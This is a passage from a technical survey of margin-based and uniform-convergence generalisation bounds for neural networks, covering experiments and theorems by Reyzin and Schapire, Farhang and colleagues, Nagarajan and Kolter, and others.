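| Splice | 3.18 | 3.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Reyzin and Schapire attribute arc-gv's higher test error to tree depth, shown in the last two columns. Schapire and colleagues' bound depends on the number of possible trees as well as on the margins. Breiman had tried to hold that number fixed by giving every tree the same number of leaves, but arc-gv chose deeper trees, and many more trees with 16 leaves are possible when greater depth is allowed. Single trees from arc-gv also had a larger gap between training and test error on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. The explanation is plausible for breast cancer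 and ionosphere but weak for the digits 1 and 7, where the depths are almost equal and arc-gv's test error is still nearly double.

Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, single-test trees that all have the same complexity. Arc-gv lost its advantage. AdaBoost's average margins were two to four times larger, and its test error was slightly lower on four of the five datasets. This agrees with the margin explanation, but a decisive test would need trees of fixed complexity for which arc-gv had larger margins overall, and they found none. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) later proved a sharper bound than Breiman's by using a different point in the margin distribution instead of the smallest margin, and concluded that the smallest margin may not be crucial.

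Reyzin and Schapire's defence is harder to use for neural networks. In boosting, tree complexity is a separate term that can rise unnoticed while the margins grow, whereas the spectrally normalised margin is already divided by the theorem's measure of complexity.

### Wider networks and label noise

Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, found a similar failure in convolutional networks. They changed the width of a network rather than setting its margins directly, and tracked the normalised margins during training to see whether they could use them to tell when test error starts to rise. They divided the margins by an upper estimate of the product of spectral norms, without the correction factor in $R_A$.

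The network had five convolutional layers, and the training set was CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly permuted. With 50 channels per layer (92,610 parameters), test error began to rise after about 10 epochs, while training error kept falling to zero. The small normalised margins grew throughout training, but the large ones grew only until about epoch 10 and then shrank. The share of training images with a normalised margin of at most 9.8 therefore fell and rose with the test error, and someone tracking it could have stopped training near the lowest test error.

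With 400 channels, or about 5.8 million parameters, test error rose in much the same way, but this time the whole margin distribution kept improving, so the margins did not indicate overfitting.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by the network's capacity relative to the data. A network with limited capacity can fit the last difficult images, many of them presumably mislabelled, only by shrinking some of its large margins, whereas one with ample capacity can fit them and enlarge every other margin too. Capacity in this sense depends on more than the number of parameters per image. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images like CIFAR-10, the large margins of the 400-channel network did shrink late in training. ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, improved all its margins on CIFAR-100 but not on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

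Zhu and colleagues use an inequality of the same form as before, with $C/\bar\gamma$ as the complexity term. Capacity enters through $C$, which is proportional to the Rademacher complexity of all networks of that design whose Lipschitz bound is at most 1. They treat $C$ as a constant and argue that it becomes too large in very wide networks. But $C$ is the same at epoch 10 and epoch 100, so a large $C$ cannot by itself make test error rise while the margins improve. It only makes the bound too loose to rule out such a rise.

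The account is also somewhat circular, because a network is judged to have too much capacity when all its margins improve, and that is the failure the account is supposed to explain. It still gives a usable warning, since checking the training margins requires no test images. The success with 50 channels also calls for some caution, because Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold of 9.8 after finding that the share of margins below it correlated best with test error.

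The normalised margins were still partly informative about test error in the wide networks. At 400 channels, test error had two dips, and the 95th percentile of the margins showed both. For a ResNet-18 on the same noisy data, it also showed two dips, but the margins were larger at the dip with higher test error. The results also depended on how the spectral norms were estimated. For 400 channels, Zhu and colleagues' quick estimate put the product of the norms at around $10^{19}$, while power iteration gave values around $10^3$. Power iteration is more accurate and can make the margins informative for wider networks, but they became unreliable again as the networks grew.

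### Setting a normalised margin in advance

Farhang and colleagues went further and chose the normalised margin before training. They worked mainly with a Frobenius-normalised margin, which for a network with layers $A_1,\dots,A_L$ is

$$\bar\gamma_F=\text{margin}\times\prod_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\sqrt{d_i}}{\lVert A_i\rVert_F}\times\frac{\sqrt{d_0}}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

where $d_0$ is the number of input coordinates and $d_i$ the number of units in layer $i$. For the earlier example network with layers $2I$ and $I$, four units per layer, inputs of length 1 and margins of 1, this gives $1\times\tfrac24\times\tfrac22\times\tfrac21=1$.

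The recipe fixes each part of the formula:

1. Rescale every training image to length $\sqrt{d_0}$, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.
2. Train with a squared loss that asks for an output of $\alpha$ for the correct class and 0 for the others. At zero loss, every margin is exactly $\alpha$.
3. After each training step, rescale every layer to Frobenius norm $\sqrt{d_i}$.

All the fractions are then 1, and a network trained to zero loss has $\bar\gamma_F=\alpha$ on every training image. Cross-entropy does not fix the margins this way, because they can grow for as long as training continues.

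The recipe controls the *spectrally* normalised margin only loosely. For a hidden layer of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, it fixes the Frobenius norm at 70.7, so the spectral norm can be anywhere between 1 and 70.7.

### Reversing the 2017 ordering

Farhang and colleagues first reproduced the pattern that Bartlett and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10. They trained two fully connected networks, each five layers deep and 5,000 units wide, on 1,000 MNIST images, one with true labels and one with random labels. They then repeated the training with fixed weight norms and a much higher target for the random labels.

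| Experiment | Weight norms | Target, true labels | Target, random labels | Larger spectrally normalised margins | Test accuracy, true and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Free | 1 | 10 | True labels | 81% and 8.3% |
| Reversal | Fixed | 1 | 100 | Random labels | 81% and 10% |

(For the true-label network in the first row, the paper's appendix gives 88% instead of 81%.)

The reproduction was designed to give the random-label network larger raw margins, but its margins were smaller after spectral normalisation. If both networks came close to their targets, $R_A$ must have been more than ten times larger for random labels. This supports the 2017 finding that random labels require larger weights. In the reversal, the random-label network's margins were about 100 times larger than the true-label network's. The recipe held the Frobenius norms of the weights fixed, so the weights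 could not grow to match, and $R_A$ was less than 100 times larger for random labels.

So a network can have larger normalised margins than another of the same design and still generalise far worse. This refutes the simplest reading of the 2017 plots, that the network whose margin distribution lies further to the right generalises better.

It does not refute the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on test error. In fact, the theorem and the reversal together have a consequence for the bound. Write $p_{\text{true}}(\bar\gamma)$ and $p_{\text{random}}(\bar\gamma)$ for the shares of spectrally normalised margins up to $\bar\gamma$, as before. As explained earlier, the random-label network's bound is, with high probability, at least about 0.9 at every threshold. The true-label network has smaller normalised margins and practically the same $C$, and therefore

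$$0.9\;\lesssim\;p_{\text{random}}(\bar\gamma)+\frac{C}{\bar\gamma}\;\le\;p_{\text{true}}(\bar\gamma)+\frac{C}{\bar\gamma}.$$

The bound for the true-label network is therefore also at least about 0.9, although its test error is 19%. The published constants already make the bound vacuous here, but this argument holds for *any* valid constant, so a sharper proof that only lowered $C$ could not produce a useful guarantee for this network. This is evidence against the most favourable interpretation of the 2017 experiment, that the bound has the right form and only its constant is too large.

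The reversal shows that the order of the normalised margins depends on how the networks are trained. The sympathetic reading could still hold if the largest attainable margins separate true from random labels. The true-label network in the reversal had a target of only 1, and nothing suggests that this was the most it could reach. If both networks had been trained to the largest normalised margin they could attain, the true-label network might well have had the larger one again, because it has fewer similar images with conflicting labels to fit. Settling this would require raising the target for both labellings until training fails and comparing the highest normalised margins reached.

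The reversal also provides little evidence about causation among networks that can generalise, because larger margins could not have helped a network trained on random labels.

The training set is also small. Five layers of this width have about 79 million weights, or 79,000 per training image, compared with 24 to 35 per image in the networks that Zhang and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, these networks have enormous capacity relative to the data, so one would expect margins to be least informative here. An AlexNet trained on 50,000 photographs might not be able to reach such large margins on random labels.

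### Twin networks

A better test of causation is to hold the normalised margins equal and check whether test accuracy still differs. Farhang and colleagues trained pairs of two-layer networks on the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST images with the same target margin. One network in each pair was also trained to fit an "attack set" of 1,000 further images with random labels. The two networks had very similar Frobenius-normalised margins on the 500 shared images, but their test accuracies were 81% and 35%.

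A uniform guarantee covers every network of the design, however someone found its weights, so it covers the attacked network even though that network had 1,500 training images, most of them mislabelled. Applied to the 500 shared images, a bound based on Frobenius-normalised margins would give both networks nearly the same value. To hold for the attacked network, that value would have to be at least about 0.65, the network's test error, so the bound would also be about that high for the twin, whose error is 0.19.

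A more serious limitation is that the networks match only in their *Frobenius*-normalised margins. For networks with 784 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and ten outputs, the recipe allows the product of spectral norms to vary by a factor of nearly 90. Fitting 1,000 random labels may have made the attacked network much steeper. The pair is therefore a clear counterexample for Frobenius normalisation, but $R_A$ might still have distinguished the two networks.

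Farhang and colleagues also made matched pairs of networks without using any mislabelled images. They drew random weights for a seven-layer network until it classified five MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 correctly. They then trained a second network by gradient descent to give the same outputs on those five images, with the same Frobenius norms. They made 1,000 such pairs at each of several widths, and at some widths the sampled and trained networks differed significantly in average test accuracy. Similar differences appeared for other pairs of digits and for dogs and ships in CIFAR-10. Since the margins were almost identical, the difference must come from something else, perhaps the training method.

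Five images is a tiny training set, and the method cannot handle many more, because a classifier that guesses at random fits five binary labels once in 32 attempts and each extra image doubles the number of attempts. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used up to 32 images. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, randomly sampled convolutional networks averaged about 83% test accuracy, compared with 96.3% for SGD from a suitable starting point.

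Most of the SGD networks also had larger margins relative to their steepness, so that comparison alone doesn't separate the two explanations. But Peleg and Hein also stopped SGD after one epoch, when its normalised losses were similar to those of the sampled networks. Among networks with about the same normalised loss, those trained by SGD were more accurate on average. As with the sampled twins, the training method affects test accuracy in ways that the normalised margin does not measure.

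Peleg and Hein also found a problem with Frobenius normalisation when they compared sampled networks of different widths at the same normalised loss. Wider networks appeared to generalise better when they divided the margins by the product of Frobenius norms, but worse when they divided by the steepest slope found at any training or test image. The product of Frobenius norms exceeds the true steepness by more when the weight matrices have higher rank, so it is a poor basis for comparing different widths. This problem does not affect Farhang and colleagues' twins, because both networks in a pair have the same design.

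The five-image twins may exaggerate how much the training method matters on larger training sets. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a technique from statistical physics to estimate the typical test accuracy of random networks that fit up to 600 images. Their networks had weights of only $+1$ or $-1$. For one such network on MNIST, gradient descent's test accuracy was 30 percentage points higher than random sampling's with 30 training images and 14 points higher with 600. The advantage generally shrank with more training images on Fashion-MNIST too.

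### Where a larger margin does help

Farhang and colleagues also tested whether the margin has an effect in ordinary training, without random labels or sampled weights. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images and changed the normalised margin in three ways: by varying the initial weight scale with the target fixed at 1, by varying the target with the weights free to grow, and by varying the target with the full recipe.

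Test accuracy rose with the normalised margin in all three experiments. When Farhang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of Frobenius norms, the three curves lay close together. This agreement is stronger evidence than a correlation over many hyperparameters. If the initial weights affected accuracy other than through the normalised margin, there would be no particular reason for their curve to match the one from changing the target margin.

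This still does not show that the margin alone is responsible. A network with large initial weights and a small target can fit the training set by changing its initial random function only slightly, whereas a larger target forces it to learn more from the data. Any quantity that measures the balance between the initial function and what the network learns would produce similar curves.

### A Gaussian-process model

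Farhang and colleagues turned this idea into a model. If one draws the weights of a very wide network at random, its outputs follow a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs on any set of images have a joint normal distribution. Now keep only the random networks whose outputs on the training images are exactly $+\gamma$ or $-\gamma$, according to the label. On a new image, the outputs of these networks are normally distributed with

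$$\text{mean }\gamma\,C_1\quad\text{and variance }\sigma^{2L}C_2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the weights in each of the $L$ layers. $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the images, and $C_1$ also depends on the labels, but neither depends on $\gamma$ or $\sigma$. The mean is what the data imply about the new image, and the variance is the noise left over from the random weights. The ratio $\gamma/\sigma^L$ is a normalised margin that determines how large the mean is relative to the noise.

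Suppose $C_1$ has the correct sign and size 0.5, and $C_2=1$. A randomly chosen network of this kind then classifies that image correctly about 54% of the time with a normalised margin of 0.2, 84% of the time with a margin of 2, and almost always with a margin of 6. *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (2021) had already recommended maximising the same ratio, either by fixing the weight norms and using a loss that enlarges margins, or by fixing the margin and penalising large weights.

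Farhang and colleagues tested a prediction of the model. Averaging the outputs of $k$ networks divides the variance by $k$, which has the same effect as multiplying the normalised margin by $\sqrt k$. An average of 100 networks with margin 0.2 should therefore do as well as a single network with margin 2. They trained five-layer networks to tell even from odd digits, with targets between 0.001 and 10. Averages of many small-margin networks reached the same test accuracy as single large-margin networks, and the curves closely resembled those from the Gaussian process.

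This accounts for both the positive result and the reversal. A larger margin suppresses the noise, but it can at best raise accuracy to that of the mean prediction, which depends on $C_1$ and therefore on the labels. With true labels, $C_1$ usually has the correct sign, so less noise means fewer errors. With random labels, $C_1$ contains no information about new images, and a target of 100 only makes the network's wrong answers more consistent.

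The model fits the randomly sampled networks less well. It describes typical networks in the limit of infinite width, where random sampling and gradient descent should lead to similar predictions. But at some widths, the real networks produced by the two methods differed even though their normalised margins matched.

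## Sample size and the limits of uniform convergence

Networks usually make fewer errors on new images when they have more training images. The complexity term of the 2017 bound also shrinks, but only if spectral complexity and the margins stay roughly the same. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found experimentally that the bound can grow with the training set. They also constructed learning problems in which no two-sided bound based on uniform convergence can give a useful guarantee, even one restricted to the classifiers that training produces.

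### How the bounds change as the training set grows

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer, fully connected networks, 1,024 units wide, on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST images. They used SGD with a batch size of 1 and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With the threshold $\gamma=10$, this stopping rule keeps the first term of the bound at or below 0.01 for every network, so only the complexity term can differ much between them.

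Test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, while the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. The complexity terms of the bounds by Bartlett and colleagues and by Neyshabur and colleagues, both of which used the initial weights as the reference, grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Each doubling of the training set therefore cut test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least 60%.

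Most of this growth comes from the product of spectral norms, which grows like $n$. Dividing by the $\sqrt n$ in the bound leaves $\sqrt n$. The rest comes from the correction factors, which include the distance of the weights from their starting point. The normalised value of a raw margin of 10 fell at least as fast as $n^{-0.68}$.

Without constants and logarithms, the plotted margin bounds lie between roughly 10,000 and 300,000. Nagarajan and Kolter note that even the older bounds based on counting weights shrink as the training set grows. One of these is of order depth times width divided by $\sqrt n$, which for these networks falls from about 450 at 128 images to 28 at 32,768. These values are still vacuous, but they are far smaller than the margin bounds.

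In a later thesis, Nagarajan reports how the results depend on the threshold and the training settings:

| Setting | Test error | Margin bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1, $\gamma=10$ | $n^{-0.43}$ | $n^{0.68}$ |
| The same, with $\gamma$ at the median margin | $n^{-0.43}$ | $n^{0.48}$ |
| Batch size 32 | $n^{-0.44}$ | $n^{-0.23}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | $n^{-0.35}$ | $n^{-0.066}$ |

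Raising the threshold to the median margin slows the bounds' growth with training set size but does not stop it. It also makes the first term of the bound 0.5, so the bound cannot guarantee a test error below 50%. The growth does not occur in every setting. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fall as the training set grows, although the exponent of the decline is only about half that for test error.

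Batch size is a separate problem. With 16,384 training images, smaller batches lowered test error but raised the bounds by a couple of orders of magnitude. Nagarajan suspects noise is the cause, since steps based on fewer images are more erratic and may carry the weights further. Two networks that start with the same weights and train on the same images in a different order end up further apart as the training set grows. Yet Nagarajan found that test error barely changed along a straight line between the weights learned from two different samples. Much of the movement in the weights therefore seems to have little effect on test error, but it still raises the bounds.

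Nagarajan also checked whether the bounds failed because the training margins were unrepresentative. A network could have a simple decision boundary and still produce unusually large outputs at its training images, which would make its margins larger there than on test images. A bound based on training margins would then have to be large, because its complexity term also limits the difference between training and test margins. But in the MNIST networks this difference shrank like $n^{-0.33}$ and was well below 10 for large training sets. The training margins were therefore fairly representative, and the bounds failed for some other reason.

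These results count against the claim that normalised margins *explain* generalisation. An explanation of why a network predicts well should account for why it predicts better with more data, but in the small-batch setting the normalised margins shrink as the training set grows. The results do not affect the comparison between true and random labels, because both networks there have the same number of training images.

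### A linear classifier that memorises noise

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, which requires training and test error to be close for every function in a class at once. They used an example simple enough to work out by hand to show how it can fail.

Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal its label, and $D$ noise coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The signal coordinates are $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise coordinates form a vector $z$ of independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance $32/D$.

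The classifier is linear and predicts the sign of its output. Its weights start at zero, and it takes one gradient step of size 1, which adds each training input multiplied by its label. The learned weights are

$$w_{\text{signal}}=2nu,\qquad w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_{i=1}^n y_iz_i.$$

The classifier has learned the signal, but it has also stored the sum of all its training noise.

On a new input, the signal contributes $2nu\cdot2yu=4y$ to the output. The input's noise is unrelated to the stored noise, so its contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{n/D}$. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the standard deviation is about 1, and the signal outweighs the noise on all but about 4 in 100,000 new inputs.

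A training input has the same signal, but the stored sum also includes its noise vector, which adds $y_i\lVert z_i\rVert^2$, or about $32y_i$, to the output. Reversing the sign of the input's noise coordinates, without changing its signal or label, reverses the sign of this contribution. The table gives the typical contributions, multiplied by the label so that a positive total means a correct answer.

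| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 ± 1 |
| Training, noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier therefore gets nearly every new input right and every noise-reversed training input wrong.

An ordinary margin bound is weak here. For linear classifiers, its main term is the length of the weight vector times the length of the inputs, divided by $\gamma\sqrt n$. The stored noise gives the weight vector a length of $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36. The factors of $\sqrt n$ cancel, so the term is about 0.94 for every $n$, before any constants.

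### Why a smaller class does not help

One might hope to rescue the bound by finding a property of the learned weights that describes a smaller class. Nagarajan and Kolter rule this out by considering the smallest class that could possibly be useful. They first discard a set of unlucky training samples with total probability at most $\delta$, as any bound may. Let $\mathcal S_\delta$ be the samples that remain and $\mathcal H_\delta$ the classifiers that training produces from them. The tightest uniform convergence bound is then

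$$\sup_{S\in\mathcal S_\delta}\;\sup_{h\in\mathcal H_\delta}\;\big|\,\text{test error of }h-\text{error of }h\text{ on }S\,\big|,$$

for the best choice of which samples to discard. Removing any more classifiers would leave out some that training really produces.

The noise-reversed training set makes this quantity large. A Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric, so $-z$ is as likely as $z$ whatever the label, and the noise-reversed version of a random sample has the same distribution as the sample itself. Each of the two is discarded with probability at most $\delta$, so both remain with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

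If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, this probability is at least 1/2. The learned classifier almost always has a test error below some small $\epsilon$ and almost always misclassifies the whole reversed set, so there must be a sample $S$ for which all of these conditions hold. Its classifier belongs to $\mathcal H_\delta$ and its reversed version $S'$ belongs to $\mathcal S_\delta$. The classifier has a test error of at most $\epsilon$ and an error of 1 on $S'$, so the bound is at least $1-\epsilon$.

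Nagarajan and Kolter prove this for any $\epsilon$, provided that $D$ is at least of order $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\epsilon)$. The true generalisation gap is at most $\epsilon$, yet the best possible bound of this kind is nearly vacuous. Each classifier is misleading on only a few samples, but these samples differ between classifiers, so discarding them all would leave almost no samples.

The result also covers bounds whose value depends on the classifier, as the 2017 bound's does through $R_A$. For most training samples, a value valid in both directions has to allow for the classifier's failure on its own reversed set.

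### Two spheres and a ReLU network

The linear example has noise coordinates and more dimensions than training examples. To test whether ordinary training can produce the same effect without either feature, Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,096 and 65,536 points, using SGD with a batch size of 64. As on MNIST, they stopped when 99% of the points had a margin of at least 10.

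Test error fell like $n^{-0.5}$. The researchers built the bad set by moving every training point straight across to the other sphere and switching its label. Because each class is spread evenly over its sphere, the bad set has the same distribution as the training set. The network misclassified every point in the bad set, at every training set size.

Plots of the decision boundary show why. Around a training point, the boundary bulges outwards so far that the nearest point on the other sphere, 0.1 away, gets the same label. Near random test points, the boundary mostly stays between the spheres. The network misclassifies the bad set because it leaves too much room around its training points, so a greater distance from the boundary is not always better.

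Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, which makes them generalise, but has many small fluctuations, which make uniform convergence fail. The sphere experiment supports this for one data set. It measures the failure in a trained network rather than proving it from a formula for the learned weights.

### What follows for margin bounds

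The result about two-sided bounds also applies to the 2017 theorem, even though the theorem gives only an upper limit on test error. Its proof limits how far test error can exceed training error through Rademacher complexity, an average over random signs that does not change when all the signs are switched. The same complexity term therefore also limits how far training error can exceed test error, and in the constructed problems this term has to be large.

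The argument does not apply to a truly one-sided bound. On the reversed set, the classifier's error is far above its test error, but a guarantee only has to rule out a test error far above the training error. In the linear example, a one-sided bound for $\mathcal H_\delta$ is trivial once we remove the rare classifiers with high test error. Every remaining classifier has a test error of at most $\epsilon$, so its test error cannot exceed its training error by more than $\epsilon$. This bound does not explain generalisation, because choosing the class requires already knowing the test errors. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to one-sided bounds, but they know of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

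The theorem does not show that uniform convergence fails for an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. Showing this would require a way of altering the training photographs and labels that leaves their distribution unchanged but makes the network fail on the altered data, and photographs have no obvious symmetry that would allow this.

In the linear example, training margins are nine times the typical test margins, whereas Nagarajan found only a small difference between the two for networks trained on MNIST. The mechanism that makes the bounds grow on MNIST may therefore differ somewhat from the one in the linear example.

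Both the theorem and the measurements concern training without explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence might still work with regularisation such as weight decay, but they regard that case as less important because networks also generalise without it.

### Proving a bound for a substitute

In the linear example, removing the noise weights leaves a classifier with only a few parameters, for which uniform convergence works well. Nagarajan and Kolter objected that a bound on this simpler classifier does not fully explain why the original one generalises. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, developed a way to connect the two classifiers.

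For a learned classifier $h$ and any substitute $Q$, which they call a surrogate, the generalisation gap is the sum of three differences:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{test}(h)-\text{train}(h)={}&\big[\text{test}(h)-\text{test}(Q)\big]\\&+\big[\text{test}(Q)-\text{train}(Q)\big]\\&+\big[\text{train}(Q)-\text{train}(h)\big].\end{aligned}$$

Uniform convergence only has to control the second difference, and other methods can handle the first and third. In the linear example, where $Q$ has its noise weights set to zero, the third difference is zero for almost all samples. The first difference is small because the stored noise rarely affects the prediction on a new input.

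Negrea and colleagues worked this out in detail for an artificial classifier of bit strings. The correct label depends on whether more than half of a string's bits are 1. The learned classifier misclassifies a string only if the string was not in the training set but its opposite, with every bit flipped, was. It makes almost no errors on new strings but normally misclassifies every string in the flipped version of its training set, so uniform convergence fails as before.

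To construct their surrogate, they replace the first $k$ bits of each training string with random bits, label the new strings correctly, retrain, and average over the possible replacements. The surrogate has the same average test error as the original classifier, but its expected error on the flipped training set is about $2^{-k}$, compared with nearly 1 for the original. For 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, replacing 20 bits is enough to bound the original classifier's expected test error at 1.4%.

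This example is as artificial as the one it addresses, and the classifier's test error is easy to calculate directly. The same paper also covers a more substantial case, linear regression with more coefficients than training examples. In this setting, the shortest weight vector that fits noisy labels exactly can still predict almost as well as possible. Uniform convergence fails for this fit, but under suitable conditions on the inputs it holds for a surrogate fitted to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels.

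The argument shows that uniform convergence can be useful even when it fails for the learned classifiers. Applying the argument to a deep network would require finding a suitable surrogate and proving that its test error is close to the network's. The surrogate for regression depends on knowing which part of each label is noise, and the surrogate for bit strings depends on knowing the labelling rule.

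### Bounds based on compression

Wilson argues that the existing theory already explains why large networks generalise, provided that one uses PAC-Bayes bounds or the related bounds for countable classes. The simplest of these assigns each possible classifier $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$ before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class then satisfies

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

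The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each classifier $h$ separately and assigns $h$ a share of the permitted failure probability equal to its prior probability $P(h)$. A classifier with a high prior probability therefore gets a tight bound, however many other classifiers the class contains.

One natural prior favours classifiers with short descriptions. If a network can be reconstructed from a file of $C$ bits, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln2+2\ln C$. For a network that fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the bound on test error is 0.24 at 95% confidence. Storing each of the small AlexNet's 1.39 million weights in 32 bits would give a bound of about 17.5, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

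This bound also distinguishes true from random labels. Anyone who has the training images and a network that fits them perfectly can recover all the labels, so the network's description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the labels. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and only a tiny share of labellings have a much shorter description. The bound for a network that fits random labels is therefore about 1.07 or more, which is vacuous, as it should be. True labels have no such minimum, because they follow patterns that a short description might capture.

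Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues' bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters. The formula above gives a value that low only if the network can be described in about 4,000 bits or fewer. None of the bounds based on spectral norms described so far is close to 16.6%.

These successes are compatible with Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem. The compression bound applies to the network reconstructed from the file. In the linear example, a short file could store the signal weights and give the resulting classifier a strong guarantee, but to reproduce the original exactly, the file would also have to store a million noise weights. In a survey of earlier bounds, Nagarajan lists non-vacuous values only for modified networks, for instance those that had been compressed or had randomness added to their weights. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that such changes may work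 by suppressing the part of the weights that stores noise.

A compression bound does not explain why training finds compressible networks. Wilson reports evidence that larger networks favour simpler solutions and calls the reason a "fascinating open question". The 2017 theorem similarly does not explain why training finds networks with large normalised margins.

Opinions still differ on how much damage the 2019 paper did. In April 2026, one commentator judged that it had ended the attempt to explain deep learning with bounds of this kind. The same writer soon took a kinder view of the field as a whole in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, prompted by research on very wide networks that has led to a practical method for transferring training settings from narrow networks to wide ones. But the essay still calls the 2019 result "genuinely damning" for the older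 PAC-Bayes and uniform convergence approaches.

That criticism seems fair for bounds based on weight norms, at least as explanations of unregularised training with small batches. It is too broad to cover PAC-Bayes, which has produced non-vacuous bounds for compressed networks. Nagarajan and Kolter claimed only to cast doubt on whether uniform convergence could fully explain generalisation.

### When no bound can be tight everywhere

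Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved a different kind of limit, which applies to any proof technique. They call a bound computed only from the training set, the learned classifier and the class it belongs to uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for every training algorithm and every source of data. No such bound is uniformly tight if the class has a VC dimension of at least $2n$.

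Classifiers that fit the training set equally well can have very different test errors. Suppose that the class can label $2n$ points in every possible way, and that the learned classifier fits the $n$ points in the training set. If the algorithm was biased towards the true labelling rule from the start and returned it, the test error is zero. If instead the true labels are random and the algorithm returned one of the many classifiers that fit, that classifier is wrong on about half of the unseen points. These make up at least half of the total, so the test error is about 1/4 or more.

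A bound computed only from the classifier and the training set must give the same value in both situations, so in one of them it is off by at least about 1/8. Gastpar and colleagues show that any estimate that is reliable in the first situation fails for roughly half of all combinations of algorithm and data source in the second.

In their view, the result covers bounds based on margins and spectral norms, and they illustrate it with a simple margin bound. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, a flat surface through the centre separates the two classes, and the algorithm is biased towards that surface. The classifier makes no errors, but many inputs lie close to the surface, so the smallest margin is tiny and the bound is large.

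Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain sets of functions well, no bound for that algorithm can be tight on every data source, even a bound that uses a complete description of the algorithm. In one example with 11 classes, the test error is always either 0 or about 0.91. Any estimate of it is off by about 0.45 or more with a probability above 0.4, which is little better than guessing between the two values at random.

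These theorems are broader than Nagarajan and Kolter's because they cover every kind of bound, whether or not it uses uniform convergence. They are also weaker, because they show only that no bound can be a tight estimate for *all* data sources. A bound could still be tight for SGD on photographs, and Gastpar and colleagues accept that some researchers may not consider uniform tightness important.

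They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for such large classes state which data sources or training algorithms it is meant for. The 2017 theorem assumes nothing about the training algorithm, and it assumes only that the data are independent examples from a single source. It can therefore cover true and random labels with one formula, but for the same reason the formula cannot be tight in every case.

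## Attempts to build a better bound

Most norm-based bounds published since 2017 are attempts to tighten one loose step in the theorem by Bartlett and colleagues. A valid bound is at least about 0.9 for a network that has memorised random CIFAR-10 labels, so a new bound can guarantee a difference between the two labellings only if it is below 0.9 for the network trained on true labels.

### Depth and width

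An older way to bound the Rademacher complexity of a deep network is to remove one layer at a time. Each removal of a ReLU costs a factor of 2, so the result contains $2^L$ for $L$ layers, multiplied by the product of the Frobenius norms. Golowich and colleagues take the exponential of the sum with random signs before removing the layers, and the logarithm afterwards. The factors of 2 then end up inside the logarithm, where $\ln 2^L$ is only $L\ln2$. With inputs of length at most $B$, the complexity is at most

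$$\frac{B\left(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\right)}{\sqrt n}\prod_{i=1}^L\lVert A_i\rVert_F.$$

For eight layers, the factor falls from 256 to 4.3. The bound still contains the product of Frobenius norms, which can be large even if no layer stretches its input. A layer with ten singular values of 1 and the rest zero has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 3.16, so the product of Frobenius norms over eight such layers is 10,000.

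Golowich and colleagues also removed the dependence on depth altogether, under a further condition. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms, a very deep network must contain a layer of almost rank one. Such a layer passes on little more than a single number, so the rest of the network is nearly a function of one variable, which is easy to cover. Up to logarithms, the factor $\sqrt{L/n}$ in the bound can then be replaced with

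$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\ln\frac{\prod_i\lVert A_i\rVert_F}{\prod_i\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma}}$$

whenever this is smaller. For ordinary networks it is not. If each layer's Frobenius norm is $c$ times its spectral norm, the logarithm is $L\ln c$, and the new expression is smaller only if $\ln c<1/\sqrt n$. For 50,000 images, $c$ would have to be below 1.0045, so practically every layer would need to have rank one.

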